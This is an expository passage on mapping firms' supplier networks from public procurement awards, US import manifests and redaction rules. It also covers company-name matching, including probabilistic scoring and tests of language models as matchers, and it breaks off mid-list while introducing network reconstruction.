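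An analyst can sometimes identify the maker from the description of the purchase, which may name the product. This has become less convenient because, according to GSA, the replacement for the old data feed does not support searching by description. The analyst may have to download an agency's records and search the text separately. The government's own product data are not a dependable alternative. Jamison (2026) reported in *GSA OIG Flags FAS Product Data Gaps in Pricing System* that GSA's inspector general had found discrepancies in manufacturers' names and part numbers.

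Award data sometimes don't show that a company worked on a contract. Google worked on Project Maven, a military program that used AI to analyze drone video, through the contractor ECS Federal. Poulson pointed out in Marketplace's *Contracts between big tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020) that the federal procurement records for this work do not mention Google.

Agencies can also switch from buying through resellers to buying directly from the original maker. In January 2026 the Army raised the ceiling of a contract with a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move by agencies toward direct buying. If the Army stops using resellers for this software, the resellers will lose links and Salesforce will gain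 one, even if soldiers keep using the same product.

### European and British notices

Public buyers in the European Union publish notices of their larger contracts on a shared website, Tenders Electronic Daily. *OpenTED Browser* (2016) presents a tool that turns the award notices into a diagram, with buyers on the left, contractors on the right, and bands between them whose thickness shows the total value of their contracts. These values come from the awards, so they do not show how much the buyers actually paid.

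The quality of the data depends on the buyers who report it. *TenderKG* (2026), a dataset of French awards from 2021 to 2023, lacks some information for this reason, and it contains no losing bidders because French buyers do not disclose them. Since February 2025, the United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023 has required most public bodies outside Scotland to publish a series of notices on a central website, from planning a purchase to the end of the contract.

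The Open Contracting Data Standard is a common format for procurement records. It gives each purchase one identifier from planning to completion, lists each party's role, and has separate fields for the contract's value and the payments made under it. *A Decade of Public Procurement in Spain* (2026) uses it for 60,456 awards by the Spanish central government. A shared format makes it easier to combine data from different countries, but any names or payments that buyers never published will still be missing.

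### Procurement as a network

Researchers have used these records mainly to look for corruption. *Corruption Risk in Contracting Markets* (2019) maps more than 4 million EU contracts as networks linking public buyers to the companies that won the contracts. It measures risk by how often a contract attracted only one bid. Earlier research had connected single bids to corruption, though they can be innocent, for example when only one company makes the product. Single bids were clustered in every country studied, sometimes among the most connected buyers and sellers and sometimes at the edge of the market. A national average could therefore mislead, so an analyst studying one company should compare its share of single-bid contracts with that of companies selling similar things to the same buyers.

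*Recurrent losers* (2026) uses Philippine records that also name the losing bidders. They cover 200,065 public works contracts from 2017 to 2025 and 615,830 appearances by bidders, about three per contract. Links can therefore run from losing companies to winning ones, which can help detect cover bidding, where a company submits a bid it intends to lose so that the chosen winner seems to have competition. Single-bid contracts have no losers and drop out of this analysis, so the two methods look for collusion in different sets of contracts.

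Neither method alone can detect that apparently separate bidders belong to the same people. *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement* (2023) addresses this by adding ownership and management data and grouping connected suppliers before mapping their contracts.

Procurement networks also change for reasons unrelated to any one supplier, so a company that suddenly gains or loses a public customer may have done nothing differently. In the Philippine data, contested contracts fell from 1,294 in August and September 2024 to 354 in the same months of 2025, so many contractors must have lost government work at once. *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption* (2022) reviews research that found a marked increase in first-time winners after changes of government in the United Kingdom and Hungary. That increase might reflect political favoritism, but the cause was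 on the buyers' side.

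## Finding foreign suppliers in import manifests

The bicycle company's main supplier, the frame factory in Taiwan, files no reports in the United States and sells nothing to the US government. The public record most likely to name it is the manifest of the ship that carries the frames. A manifest repeats details from the bill of lading for each shipment on board, and the United States publishes much of this information. Unlike annual reports, manifest data can reveal a new supplier within about two weeks of a ship's arrival.

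### What a manifest contains

Carriers send their manifests to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, which compiles the public part every day. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists 22 fields in this daily file:

- The voyage: the carrier, the ship, its country, the voyage number, the foreign port of loading, the US port of unloading and the estimated arrival date.
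- The shipment: the bill of lading number, a description of the goods, the piece count, and the quantity and weight with their units.
- The container: its number and the number of its seal.
- The parties: the names and addresses of the shipper, the consignee and the "notify party", whom the carrier tells when the goods arrive.

The daily file has no field for price or product code. The U.S. Code makes a shipment's country of origin available to the public, but the file gives the port of loading instead, which can be far from where the goods were made.

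Much of this information is unverified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inward manifest; information required; alternative forms* (2025), the carrier of a sealed container passes on the description and weight that the shipper declared, and may add that it has no reason to believe them false. CBP leaves carriers, brokers and importers to resolve discrepancies between the manifest and the importer's customs declaration, and reviews the discrepancies only in later audits. Anyone who submits a false manifest risks penalties.

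Export manifests are much less useful because, although the public can learn the name of the US company that shipped the goods, the rules forbid copying the names of foreign consignees. Manifests can therefore reveal a US company's foreign suppliers but not its foreign customers.

Most researchers buy the data from vendors such as ImportGenius or S&P Global's Panjiva. These vendors clean up the names and add their own estimates.

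### What redaction removes

An importer can ask CBP to keep its name and address out of the public data, and one request can also cover all its suppliers. The importer does not have to show that publication would harm it. The protection lasts two years, and the importer can renew it.

Redaction can remove up to six of the 22 fields: the names and addresses of the shipper, the consignee and the notify party. If the bicycle company asked for full confidentiality, the public could still see that cartons of bicycle frames travelled from Taiwan to Los Angeles on a particular ship, but not who sent or received them.

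The importer makes the confidentiality request, so a foreign supplier can disappear from one customer's shipment records and remain visible in another's. When a supplier disappears, an analyst should check whether the importer disappeared at the same time. If the importer is still listed, but with a different supplier, it is more likely to have actually switched suppliers.

A request also covers only the exact company name on it, so a company that ships under several names, or whose name a freight clerk misspells, may hide only some of its shipments.

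The regulation requires an "authorized employee, attorney or official" of the importer to submit the redaction request. Even a company whose AI system does all its buying would need a person to submit it, at least formally, so a redaction is poor evidence that the system is concealing something from its owners.

### How complete the data are

The most thorough assessment is *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2021), by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It examines Panjiva's records of US imports since 2007. Panjiva counted the equivalent of 4.63 million twenty-foot containers arriving in Los Angeles in 2019, close to the port's own count of 4.71 million, and its counts for the other large ports matched about as well. Few container shipments are missing altogether, so the gaps are in what the records cover and contain.

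The largest gap is that the United States publishes manifests only for ships. Ships carried nearly half of US imports by value in 2019, but the share varied by country: 72 percent for Japan, 64 percent for China, 52 percent for Germany, 9 percent for Mexico and 5 percent for Canada. If the bicycle company moved its frame orders to a factory in Mexico, the new supplier would probably deliver by truck and never appear in the published manifests. The share carried by ship seems to be shrinking. CBP put it at 38 percent in May 2025, according to *The Manifest Modernization Act*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Services have no manifests, so an AI-run company that bought only software and computing time would not appear in these records.

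Many of the records that do exist lack names or values. The table gives the percentage of US import records missing each item in some of the years Flaaen and colleagues covered.

| Year | Shipper's identity | Consignee's identity | Value | Product code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 4.6 |
| 2011 | 34.9 | 35.1 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 69.8 | 4.4 |
| 2013 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 67.9 | 3.5 |
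| 2015 | 23.7 | 8.0 | 63.5 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 33.5 | 14.0 | 67.0 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 67.7 | 4.8 |

Between 2012 and 2013, the share of records without an identified consignee fell from 31 percent to 8.5 percent. An analyst who compared those two years without knowing this would mistake many existing importers for new ones. In recent years the shipper has been missing about twice as often as the consignee, which makes suppliers harder to find.

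Even the values that Panjiva supplies are mostly estimates. A few shippers write a value into the description of the goods. For other shipments, Panjiva may multiply the weight by an average price from public trade statistics. If the average for bicycle frames is $40 a kilogram and the Taiwanese factory sends 2,400 kilograms, the estimate is $96,000 whether the factory charged $100,000 or $150,000. Such an estimate can't show whether a purchasing system has started to overpay its supplier.

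Panjiva also uses an algorithm to infer the product codes from the descriptions. Few codes are missing, but one shipment can contain many products, so a code may describe only some of the goods.

The company named in the consignee field may have only handled the goods. The largest consignee in 2020 was Expeditors International, a freight company, with 5.2 percent of all container volume, and the second largest was a logistics arm of UPS. Flaaen and colleagues count eight of the top ten as freight and logistics companies, although their list also includes Dole, Samsung and Chiquita, which would leave seven. Treating every consignee as a buyer would make Expeditors look like one of America's biggest buyers of foreign goods.

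Redaction can hide most of a company's import history. Walmart was obviously importing goods throughout the period, but its recorded monthly shipments are close to zero for most of it. They jump in 2007, in 2012 and sporadically between 2017 and 2021. Flaaen and colleagues suggest that some of Walmart's redaction requests had briefly expired.

Changes in a company's name can create similar jumps. *Name fragmentation as measurement error* (2026), a working paper from the data vendor Kirchner, searched raw ocean records for "WALMART INC" and found none from 2014 to 2017 but 26,057 in 2018, because earlier shipments used other versions of the name. Kirchner has a commercial interest in showing that raw names are unreliable. Panjiva tries to group different versions of a name under one company, so this problem is less likely to explain the jumps that Flaaen and colleagues found.

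### How often partners ship

More than 60 percent of US consignees have only one foreign shipper, but these consignees together account for less than 20 percent of import volume. When one of them changes supplier, the new supplier replaces the only one visible in its manifests.

Many partners also ship infrequently. Flaaen and colleagues took pairs that had traded in 2018 and counted the months in which they traded in 2019. Only 5 percent shipped every month, and 47 percent shipped in just one or two months. The monthly shippers account for a large share of total volume, although the researchers put that share at more than 50 percent in their introduction and more than 30 percent in their conclusion.

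A few months without a recorded shipment are therefore very little evidence that a relationship has ended. If the Taiwanese factory sends four shipments a year, at least eight months will have no record of it. Before deciding that the relationship has ended, an analyst should compare the gap with past gaps between that pair's shipments, and then consider how often firms ordinarily change suppliers.

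A shock can change many firms' trading links at once. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of shippers per US consignee was more than 35 percent lower than a year before. By early 2021, furniture imports had recovered to over 65 percent above their level at the end of 2019, after adjustment for seasonal patterns and trends. Roughly half of that growth came from trading relationships that had not existed at the end of 2019. A furniture importer with several new suppliers in 2021 therefore fit a pattern across much of its industry.

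### Forced labor and the choice to redact

Companies hide the names of their suppliers and customers partly to keep them from competitors. In *Redacted Identities in Shipment Records*, Schafhäutle and Sran tested whether companies also redact suppliers' names to avoid scrutiny over forced labor. US law bans imports made with forced labor, and journalists and campaigners often use manifests to connect a factory with the American companies that buy from it. According to CSIS, for example, reporters used manifests to learn that Vietnamese workers in debt bondage in Taiwan had made $400 million worth of bicycles shipped to the United States and Canada.

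Accounting professors Schafhäutle and Sran studied about 100 million Panjiva records of US imports by sea from 2013 to 2023. They found that redaction was more common in shipments from countries with a high risk of forced labor and a weak government response to it. Taken alone, this pattern could have other causes, since those countries also sell different goods.

Their stronger test uses a sequence of events that began when the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published a report linking factories in China to alleged mass transfers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Import restrictions followed, and in 2021 Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which presumes that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labor. Cotton and clothing were among the goods most affected.

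The test has a "triple-difference" design, which compares changes over time across both products and countries. In an invented example, the redacted share rises by 10 percentage points for Chinese cotton and clothing and by 4 points for other Chinese goods, an excess of 6 points. If the same comparison in other countries gives an excess of 1 point, the triple difference is 5 points. The first subtraction removes anything that affected all Chinese imports, such as a trade dispute, and the second removes anything that affected clothing everywhere.

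Schafhäutle and Sran found a significant increase in redactions for the affected shipments. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Schafhäutle's business school, described a second result in July 2026. Importers that had bought heavily from the Chinese cotton and clothing industry before the events were more likely than others to have their names disappear from the records afterwards. The effect was weaker for importers with many visible shipments, perhaps because a company that is already widely known gains little from redaction. In anonymous interviews, importers confirmed that they use confidentiality to manage risks to their reputation.

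This is good evidence that scrutiny leads to redaction, but it does not prove that the companies were hiding forced labor. Schafhäutle and Sran could not observe conditions in the factories, and they say their results do not imply that companies knowingly concealed it. Some importers may also have just found safer sources of cotton and wanted to hide them from competitors.

*Supply Chain Secrecy*, a summary from Sran's university, NYU Stern, adds that redactions are common in newer supply relationships. This makes manifests less reliable for detecting drift, because new suppliers matter most for that purpose and their names are often missing.

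### Sixteen percent or one in four

The share of records with redacted identities is about 16 percent in NYU Stern's summary and in an earlier abstract of the paper, but about one in four in Knowledge at Wharton's summary. Both figures cover 2013 to 2023, so more recent data alone cannot explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that Schafhäutle and Sran changed their definition between versions of the paper, though neither summary mentions this. A record can lack the importer's name, the supplier's name or both, and the total depends on which of these cases are counted. In the Federal Reserve figures for 2019, 14 percent of records lacked an identified consignee and 33.5 percent lacked an identified shipper, though these figures include names missing for reasons other than redaction. A careful analyst would treat 16 to 25 percent as a range and recalculate the rate for the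 product and country in question.

### The dispute over disclosure

In October 2022 a committee of business executives that advises CBP proposed making all manifest data confidential. Goodman (2022) reported in *Walmart and Intel execs just advised the government to make shipping manifests confidential* that its members came from 20 companies, including Walmart, General Motors and Intel. The committee argued in its presentation, *21st Century Customs Framework* (2022), that data breaches were becoming more common and more serious. It also complained that air, truck and rail manifests were already confidential, and that even a slight variation in a company's name could release data the company thought it had protected.

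Labor and human rights groups objected to the proposal in *Open Letter to CBP on Trade Data Transparency* (Wright, 2022). They pointed out that companies could already request confidentiality, and asked CBP to publish air, road and rail manifests too. The committee dropped the proposal in November 2022 after discussions with CBP, according to International Trade Today's *manifest confidentiality* page.

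Congress tried to open air manifests in 1996. The law still refers to "a vessel vessel or aircraft manifest", and courts have read this garbled phrase as covering only ships. Kanko's (2023) *Written Testimony Before the House Committee on Ways and Means Trade Subcommittee* calls the wording a drafting error. Goodman instead attributes the reversal to airline lobbying. Kanko runs ImportGenius, which would have more data to sell if air manifests became public.

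The U.S. Senate's *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025* (2025), or S.1259, would extend disclosure to aircraft and to vehicles arriving by land. It would also make public the cargo's tariff codes, its country of origin and the last country it passed through. An analyst would no longer have to guess product codes from descriptions, and could more easily notice goods rerouted through a third country.

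Opponents say the bill would expose confidential business information to competitors and burden companies. CSIS replies that the bill would disclose only what is already public for sea cargo, that exporters already submit the information, and that importers could still request confidentiality. The point about exporters is reasonable, but CSIS overlooks that the bill would also disclose tariff codes, which are not public for ships today. Allowing confidentiality requests reassures businesses but weakens the bill, because the importers with the most to hide could opt out of the new disclosures as easily as they can opt out of the existing ones.

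Xinjiang is CSIS's best example of the present gap. The region's customs authorities reported $2.4 billion of exports to the United States in the first half of 2025, but almost none of these shipments appear in the ocean data. CSIS suggests that they may travel by air. The bill would help test this, but some goods might also go by sea under the name of a trading company elsewhere in China.

The bill has made little progress. Senators introduced it on April 2, 2025 and sent it to the Finance Committee, and House members introduced their version, H.R. 2653, the next day. *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025 (H.R.2653 & S.1259)*, a page by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which supports the bill, still listed it as pending in both houses in August 2026. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup showed no Senate action after the committee referral. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress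 ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after introducing an earlier version in 2023.

### Reading one shipment

Suppose the Taiwanese factory sends 200 cartons of frames, too few to fill a container. A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, combines them with other customers' goods. A master bill covers everything the forwarder gave to the shipping line, and a separate house bill covers each customer's goods.

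| Field | Master bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Shipper | Forwarder, Taiwan | Frame factory, Taiwan |
| Consignee | Forwarder's US branch | Bicycle company |
| Loaded at | Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Kaohsiung, Taiwan |
| Unloaded at | Los Angeles | Los Angeles |
| Arrival | March 14, 2026 | March 14, 2026 |
| Goods | Bicycle frames, garden tools | Bicycle frames |
| Quantity | 520 cartons | 200 cartons |
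| Weight | 7,900 kg | 2,400 kg |
| Container | No. 1234567 | No. 1234567 |

The master bill alone shows only that a forwarder moved some bicycle frames from Taiwan to Los Angeles. Customs rules allow the bill to name the forwarder as both shipper and consignee. An analyst who used only the master bill would record a link between two branches of a freight company and miss the bicycle company.

The second record, the house bill, identifies the buyer. It must name the foreign seller, manufacturer or similar party as the shipper, and the party that will receive the goods in the United States as the consignee. In *Vessel Cargo Declaration; Shipments Consolidated under One Bill of Lading* (2003), a ruling reproduced by TariffLens, CBP decided that the consignee was the company buying the goods, not its forwarder. The shared container number connects the two bills, so the analyst should count the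 frames only once.

Goods shipped "to order" are an exception. A bank often holds the rights to these goods until the buyer pays. The carrier must report the party named in the order as the consignee, so the real buyer may appear only as the notify party.

The house bill lets the analyst add a dated link from the factory to the bicycle company, with a weight but no value. It does not show whether a person or an AI system placed the order, or prove that the factory made the goods itself. It also does not prove that the cartons contained frames, because that description came from the shipper. The invoice and the customs declaration would show what the company paid, but neither is public. Foreign export records can sometimes help, because Panjiva's data for some other countries include values and names that the US data lack. But Taiwan is not among the 17 countries that Flaaen and colleagues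 list, so the next best confirmation would be a statement by the factory, for example in its annual report if its shares are listed.

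## Matching company names across records

Suppose the Taiwanese frame factory's legal name is Taihe Frame Industrial Co., Ltd. A freight clerk might shorten it to "TAIHE FRAME IND CO LTD" on a house bill, and a press release might mention "Tai He Frames". In entity resolution, the analyst decides whether all three names belong to one company. The analyst can mistakenly treat one company as two (a false split) or two companies as one (a false merge).

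### Why names mislead

Large companies appear in records under many names. *Presenting Terrorizer* (2024) describes an algorithm for grouping the names of patent owners. It cites earlier work that found 20,616 versions of the names of 1,638 listed Japanese companies, an average of more than 12 each.

Much of this variation is clerical. Lenders report the names of foreign companies to Spain's central bank, where staff check them against official registers. In *Beyond Traditional Algorithms*, Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove (2025) give the example of a Portuguese pastry company whose reported name had "IND" for "INDÚSTRIA", "COM" for "COMÉRCIO" and no accents. Some lenders report a name or legal form that the company no longer uses.

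Translation adds more versions, since "Gongye Road" and "Industrial Road" can be the same street in Taiwan. Some companies trade under a name other than their legal one. *Are Customs Records Consistent Across Countries?* (Krizan, Tybout and colleagues, 2020) describes an importer listed as "CEDAR BRIDGE NURSERIES DBA WORLD CLASS FLOWERS", where DBA stands for "doing business as". A company may also keep its name after a change of owner, as the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne did when L3Harris bought it.

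Different companies can also share a name, especially a generic one such as "Pacific Trading". *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem with people. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men named Khalid Mehmood, who have different identity numbers and different fathers, but a rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

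### Cleaning names and choosing pairs

The analyst first puts the names into a standard form. Krizan and colleagues, who matched Colombian export records to US import records, converted names to capitals, removed punctuation, spelled out abbreviations and replaced Spanish terms such as "Nueva York". Cleaning can also introduce errors. Krizan and colleagues changed both "CO" and "CORP" to "CORPORATION", which would make Pacific Trading Co. and Pacific Trading Corp. identical. Allen and Hatfield (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* that "St." in an address can mean either "street" or "saint". The analyst should therefore keep the original text next to the cleaned version.

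The next step, called blocking, is to limit the number of comparisons. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, worked with 114,230 recipients of US federal contracts, which form about 6.5 billion possible pairs. Keeping only pairs whose names share a distinctive word cut this to 1.5 million. However, later steps cannot recover a true match that blocking has left out.

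Krizan and colleagues started with strict rules and loosened them gradually. They first looked for names whose first five, four or three words were identical, which produced 56 percent of their matches. They then looked for similar names in the same postal code or state. They removed each record once it was matched, so the loosest rules applied only to records that were still unmatched.

Programs often measure the similarity of two names by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into the other. "TAIHE" and "TAI HE" are one edit apart. But edit distance can be misleading. In Allen and Hatfield's test data, "NPC International" and "N.P.C. Int'l" are the same organization, while "NVC International" is a different one, although it differs from "NPC International" by only one letter.

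### Scoring one pair

The standard way to combine evidence from several fields comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains it as a comparison of two probabilities. For each field, m is the probability that the field agrees if both records belong to the same company, and u is the probability that it agrees if they belong to different companies. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are:

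- log₂(m/u) if the field agrees
- log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if it disagrees
- 0 if either value is missing

The score is the sum of the weights. Here is the calculation for a house bill and the factory's annual report, with invented probabilities:

| Field | House bill | Annual report | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | TAIHE FRAME IND CO LTD | Taihe Frame Industrial Co., Ltd. | Agrees after cleaning | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.81 |
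| City | Taichung | Taichung | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.25 |
| Street | 18 Gongye Rd | 18 Industrial Road | Disagrees | 0.80 | 0.01 | −2.31 |
| Registry number | None | 12345678 | Missing | – | – | 0 |
| Total | | | | | | +11.75 |

Two to the power of 11.75 is about 3,450, so this combination of results is about 3,450 times as likely if the two records belong to the same company as if they belong to different ones. The odds of a match also depend on the base rate of true matches among candidate pairs. The probability that this pair matches is about 78 percent if one candidate pair in 1,000 is a true match, and 97 percent if one in 100 is.

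Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. Suppose the analyst links pairs that score above 15, rejects those below 5, and sends the rest to a person. The factory's pair goes to a person. If that person knows that *gongye* means "industry", the street counts as agreeing, its weight becomes +6.32, and the total rises to 20.38, enough for a link. For given error rates, this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to a person, according to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016).

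To estimate m and u, an analyst can count how often each field agrees in pairs whose true status is known, as in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020). But adding the weights is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. Company records often break this assumption. Two sister companies may share most of their name, their street and their city because they have the same owner, and the score then counts their common ownership three times. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) adds that the choice of thresholds is subjective, and that the original method judges each pair separately, so it can link several records to the same one.

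### How often matching fails

Precision is the share of a program's links that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches it finds. If a program makes 100 links, 90 of them correct, and there are 120 true matches, its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 75 percent. The 10 wrong links are false merges, and the 30 missed matches are false splits.

US import data contain both kinds of error. For most shipments, the importer gives customs a code for the foreign manufacturer. Researchers can see this code in confidential census data, but the public cannot see it in manifests. Kamal and Monarch (2017), in *Identifying Foreign Suppliers in U.S. Import Data*, explain that importers build it from two letters for the country, three from each of the first two words of the name, up to four digits from the street address, and three letters from the city. The frame factory's code would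 be TWTAIFRA18TAI. If a clerk wrote "Tai He Frame", the code would become TWTAIHE18TAI, creating a false split. A perfume maker named Taiwan Fragrance at number 18 on a street in Tainan would get the factory's original code, creating a false merge.

Kamal and Monarch applied the rules to about 75,000 Chinese exporters and found that the code was unique for only 63.4 percent of them. Codes were more often unique within a single industry. Kamal and Monarch had to romanize the Chinese names themselves, so the real codes may differ. Krizan and colleagues found the opposite problem in imports from Colombia, where the codes implied about twice as many exporters as the Colombian records contained.

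Names and addresses worked better. Krizan and colleagues used them to match 85 percent of the value of US imports from Colombia in their sample to particular Colombian suppliers. They could match only 25 to 30 percent of individual shipments, so linking two companies is much easier than confirming a particular deal between them. Some of these matches may be wrong.

Studies can measure matching errors directly when the correct matches are known. Gschwind, Miksovic and colleagues at IBM built a system that compares companies' names, locations and industries. *Fast Record Linkage for Company Entities* (2019) reports a recall of 91 percent for the system, compared with 73 percent for simpler methods.

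### Language models as matchers

Large language models can recognize many abbreviations and weigh an address against a name. Allen and Hatfield, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested them on organization names and street addresses from US sanctions lists. On average, the models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more true matches. The test was artificial because another language model had helped write the variations. It also covered only ten countries, all with main languages that use the Roman alphabet, so it offers little evidence about how well the models would match the name of a factory in Taiwan.

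Smith and colleagues used real records that analysts at OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and similar data, had already judged as matches or non-matches. The rule-based program had a recall of 99 percent but a precision of only 84 percent, so it made many false merges. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached about 99 percent on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 99 percent and a recall of 92 percent, so it made more false splits. The language models mostly made mistakes when the two names were in different scripts, or when they treated a small typo as proof of a difference.

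These scores overstate how well the methods would work for mapping suppliers. Only about 23 percent of the pairs in the full dataset involve companies or other organizations, and a third are automatic matches that follow from earlier decisions. Both studies also gave the models pairs to judge, so the scores do not account for matches that blocking would have missed.

The Spanish central bank's test shows how small samples can mislead. It had 65 cases, nearly all true matches, so one model that accepted every pair still scored 92 percent for accuracy. The false-positive rates rise in steps of 20 percentage points, which implies only about five non-matches. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly accepted 80 percent of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 40 percent, and a simple text-similarity formula 20 percent. Some of these errors may not be false merges, because the bank also rejects misspelled names of the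 right company.

Speed is another limit. Allen and Hatfield's larger models took about three minutes to judge 400 pairs, while conventional methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore used a conventional program for the easy pairs and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model, which cut the time by 45 percent without reducing accuracy. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes another safeguard the organization has been trying. One model acts as an analyst, a second looks for reasons to distrust the analyst's decision, and a person reviews the pair if the two models disagree.

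### What identifiers solve

A shared identifier makes most name matching unnecessary. A national registry or tax number normally stays with a company when it changes its name, so it links records from before and after the change. It also distinguishes two companies with the same name. But each country has its own numbers, and they help only if both records include them.

The legal entity identifier, or LEI, is an international code for parties to financial transactions. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system, counted 3,106,013 active LEIs in the second quarter of 2026 (*Global LEI System Business Report*, 2026). Orbis, a commercial database, covers more than 460 million companies (*Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, 2026), so fewer than 1 percent of them can have an active LEI. Holders also have to renew their LEIs, and the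 renewal rate is 57.1 percent (GLEIF, *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026*, 2026), so the details behind many codes may be out of date.

The US unique entity identifier works well within federal contract data, where every recipient has one. Gupta counted 104,459 distinct recipients in the records for the 2025 financial year. A supplier that has never dealt with the government usually lacks this identifier, and the public manifest data have no field for any such code. The analyst can match a foreign supplier by name and address once, record its registry number, and use that number wherever it appears later.

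### Legal entities or corporate groups

Even with identifiers, a researcher still has to decide whether to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one node or several. Gupta tested how well programs can link subsidiaries to their parents from names alone, using the parent companies that federal contractors declare when they register. The table shows the results for the program with the highest recall, which uses a small neural network to compare the names' meanings as well as their letters.

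| Names of subsidiary and parent | Share of true links | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Identical after cleaning | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Different, with a distinctive word in common | 21.5% | 64.3% |
| No distinctive word in common | 23.5% | 4.7% |

Blue Aerospace LLC belongs to HEICO Corp, but a program could not detect that link from the names alone. Gupta tried seven ways of choosing candidate pairs, including by address, and together they picked up only 6.8 percent of the links between names with no distinctive word in common. A better matching program would not help much, because it would compare only the pairs already chosen as candidates.

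The analyst has to look up ownership instead. Publicly traded US companies list their subsidiaries in Exhibit 21 of their annual reports. Gupta checked 794 of the hardest links against these lists and confirmed 64 percent of them. The rest may still be correct, since companies can leave out minor subsidiaries.

The parent field in contract data also needs checking. Of the recipients that report a parent, 86 percent name themselves, as a company with no parent should. Gupta also compared two official versions of the data for 248 recipients and found the same parent name for only 74 percent. Some differences came from takeovers that one version did not yet include.

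Whether to group companies depends on the question. To measure how much a firm depends on one customer, it makes sense to combine companies under common control, as the 10 percent rule does. To find out who received a payment, the analyst needs separate legal entities, because grouping would hide a switch from one subsidiary to another. Grouping can also make a supplier look new when only its owner has changed, as would happen if a larger company bought the frame factory and the frames still came from the same building. It is safest to store the legal entity for every record and list its parents separately, with the dates of ownership.

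### Changes that never happened

Suppose a manufacturer has 40 suppliers and keeps all of them the next year. If 10 percent fail to match and reappear under new names, the map shows 36 continuing suppliers, four departures and four arrivals. The total is still 40, so counting suppliers doesn't reveal the error. Turnover appears to be 10 percent in each direction when it is zero.

False splits also make turnover look higher than it is. If a share t of suppliers leaves and a share s of those that remain fails to match, the apparent departure rate is t + (1 − t)s. If both shares are 10 percent, the apparent rate is 19 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

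A steady rate of false splits is fairly easy to allow for, but a rate that jumps just when the firm changes in some other way is more dangerous. For example, a company that hands its purchasing to an AI system might start sending suppliers' names to freight forwarders in a new format. The map could then show many new suppliers in the month the AI took over, even if the company had kept all its existing suppliers. This is conjecture, but an analyst could easily mistake such a formatting change for drift.

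Merging two different companies by mistake can hide a real change, such as when a firm replaces a supplier with a similarly named one. It can also create a false hub, a node with unusually many partners. If one Pacific Trading in Hong Kong has 12 customers and another in Vancouver has 15 different ones, merging them produces a trader with 27 customers that looks important. One wrong match can also lead to others, because a program that links A to B and B to C will usually treat all three as one company. When Gupta gave a program more pairs to consider, its score on individual pairs rose, but the share of corporate families it reconstructed exactly fell from 16.6 to 14.9 percent. That drop is within the margin of error, but it shows that better results on pairs do not guarantee a better map.

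One false merge can create a false cycle. Suppose the Pacific Trading in Hong Kong sells frames to the bicycle company, which sells bicycles to the chain of shops, which sells its unsold stock to the Pacific Trading in Vancouver. These four companies form an ordinary supply chain, but if the analyst merges the two traders, the goods seem to return to where they started, a pattern fraud investigators look for.

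### Checks that expose matching errors

Before interpreting suppliers' departures and arrivals, the analyst should compare each supplier that disappears with the new ones, looking for the same address, product, port and usual shipment size. If "Taihe Frame" stops shipping in March and "Tai He Bicycle Parts" starts in April from the same street, they are more likely to be one company recorded under two names than an old supplier and a new one. The second name could also belong to a successor company, which a registry might confirm.

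An analyst can test a hub or cycle by removing the weakest match joining records into a single node. If Pacific Trading then splits into two companies with different addresses and no customers in common, the hub was probably false. The analyst should read the original records behind every cycle, since a single bad match can create one.

Repeating the whole analysis with a stricter and a looser threshold also helps. If one threshold gives eight new suppliers and the other gives two, the analyst should report that range.

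An analyst can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the links. Recall is harder to estimate because no list contains the missed matches, but the analyst can check how many known name changes and subsidiaries the program finds. A deliberately wrong comparison shows how many matches arise by chance. Gupta repeated the Exhibit 21 check with lists from randomly chosen parents, and the confirmation rate for the hardest links fell from 64 percent to 0.16 percent. An analyst could also match a firm's suppliers against a register from a country where none of them operates. If the program finds many of them there, its threshold is too low.

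## Estimating the links that no record shows

Even with every name matched correctly, the analyst has only the partners that some record mentions, perhaps two of the bicycle company's five. Network reconstruction is an attempt to estimate the rest. Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing supply networks*, review its methods, which do three different jobs:

- Text extraction finds links that someone has stated in a web page, news article or filing.
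- Link prediction estimates whether two particular firms trade, using facts such as their size, industry and location.
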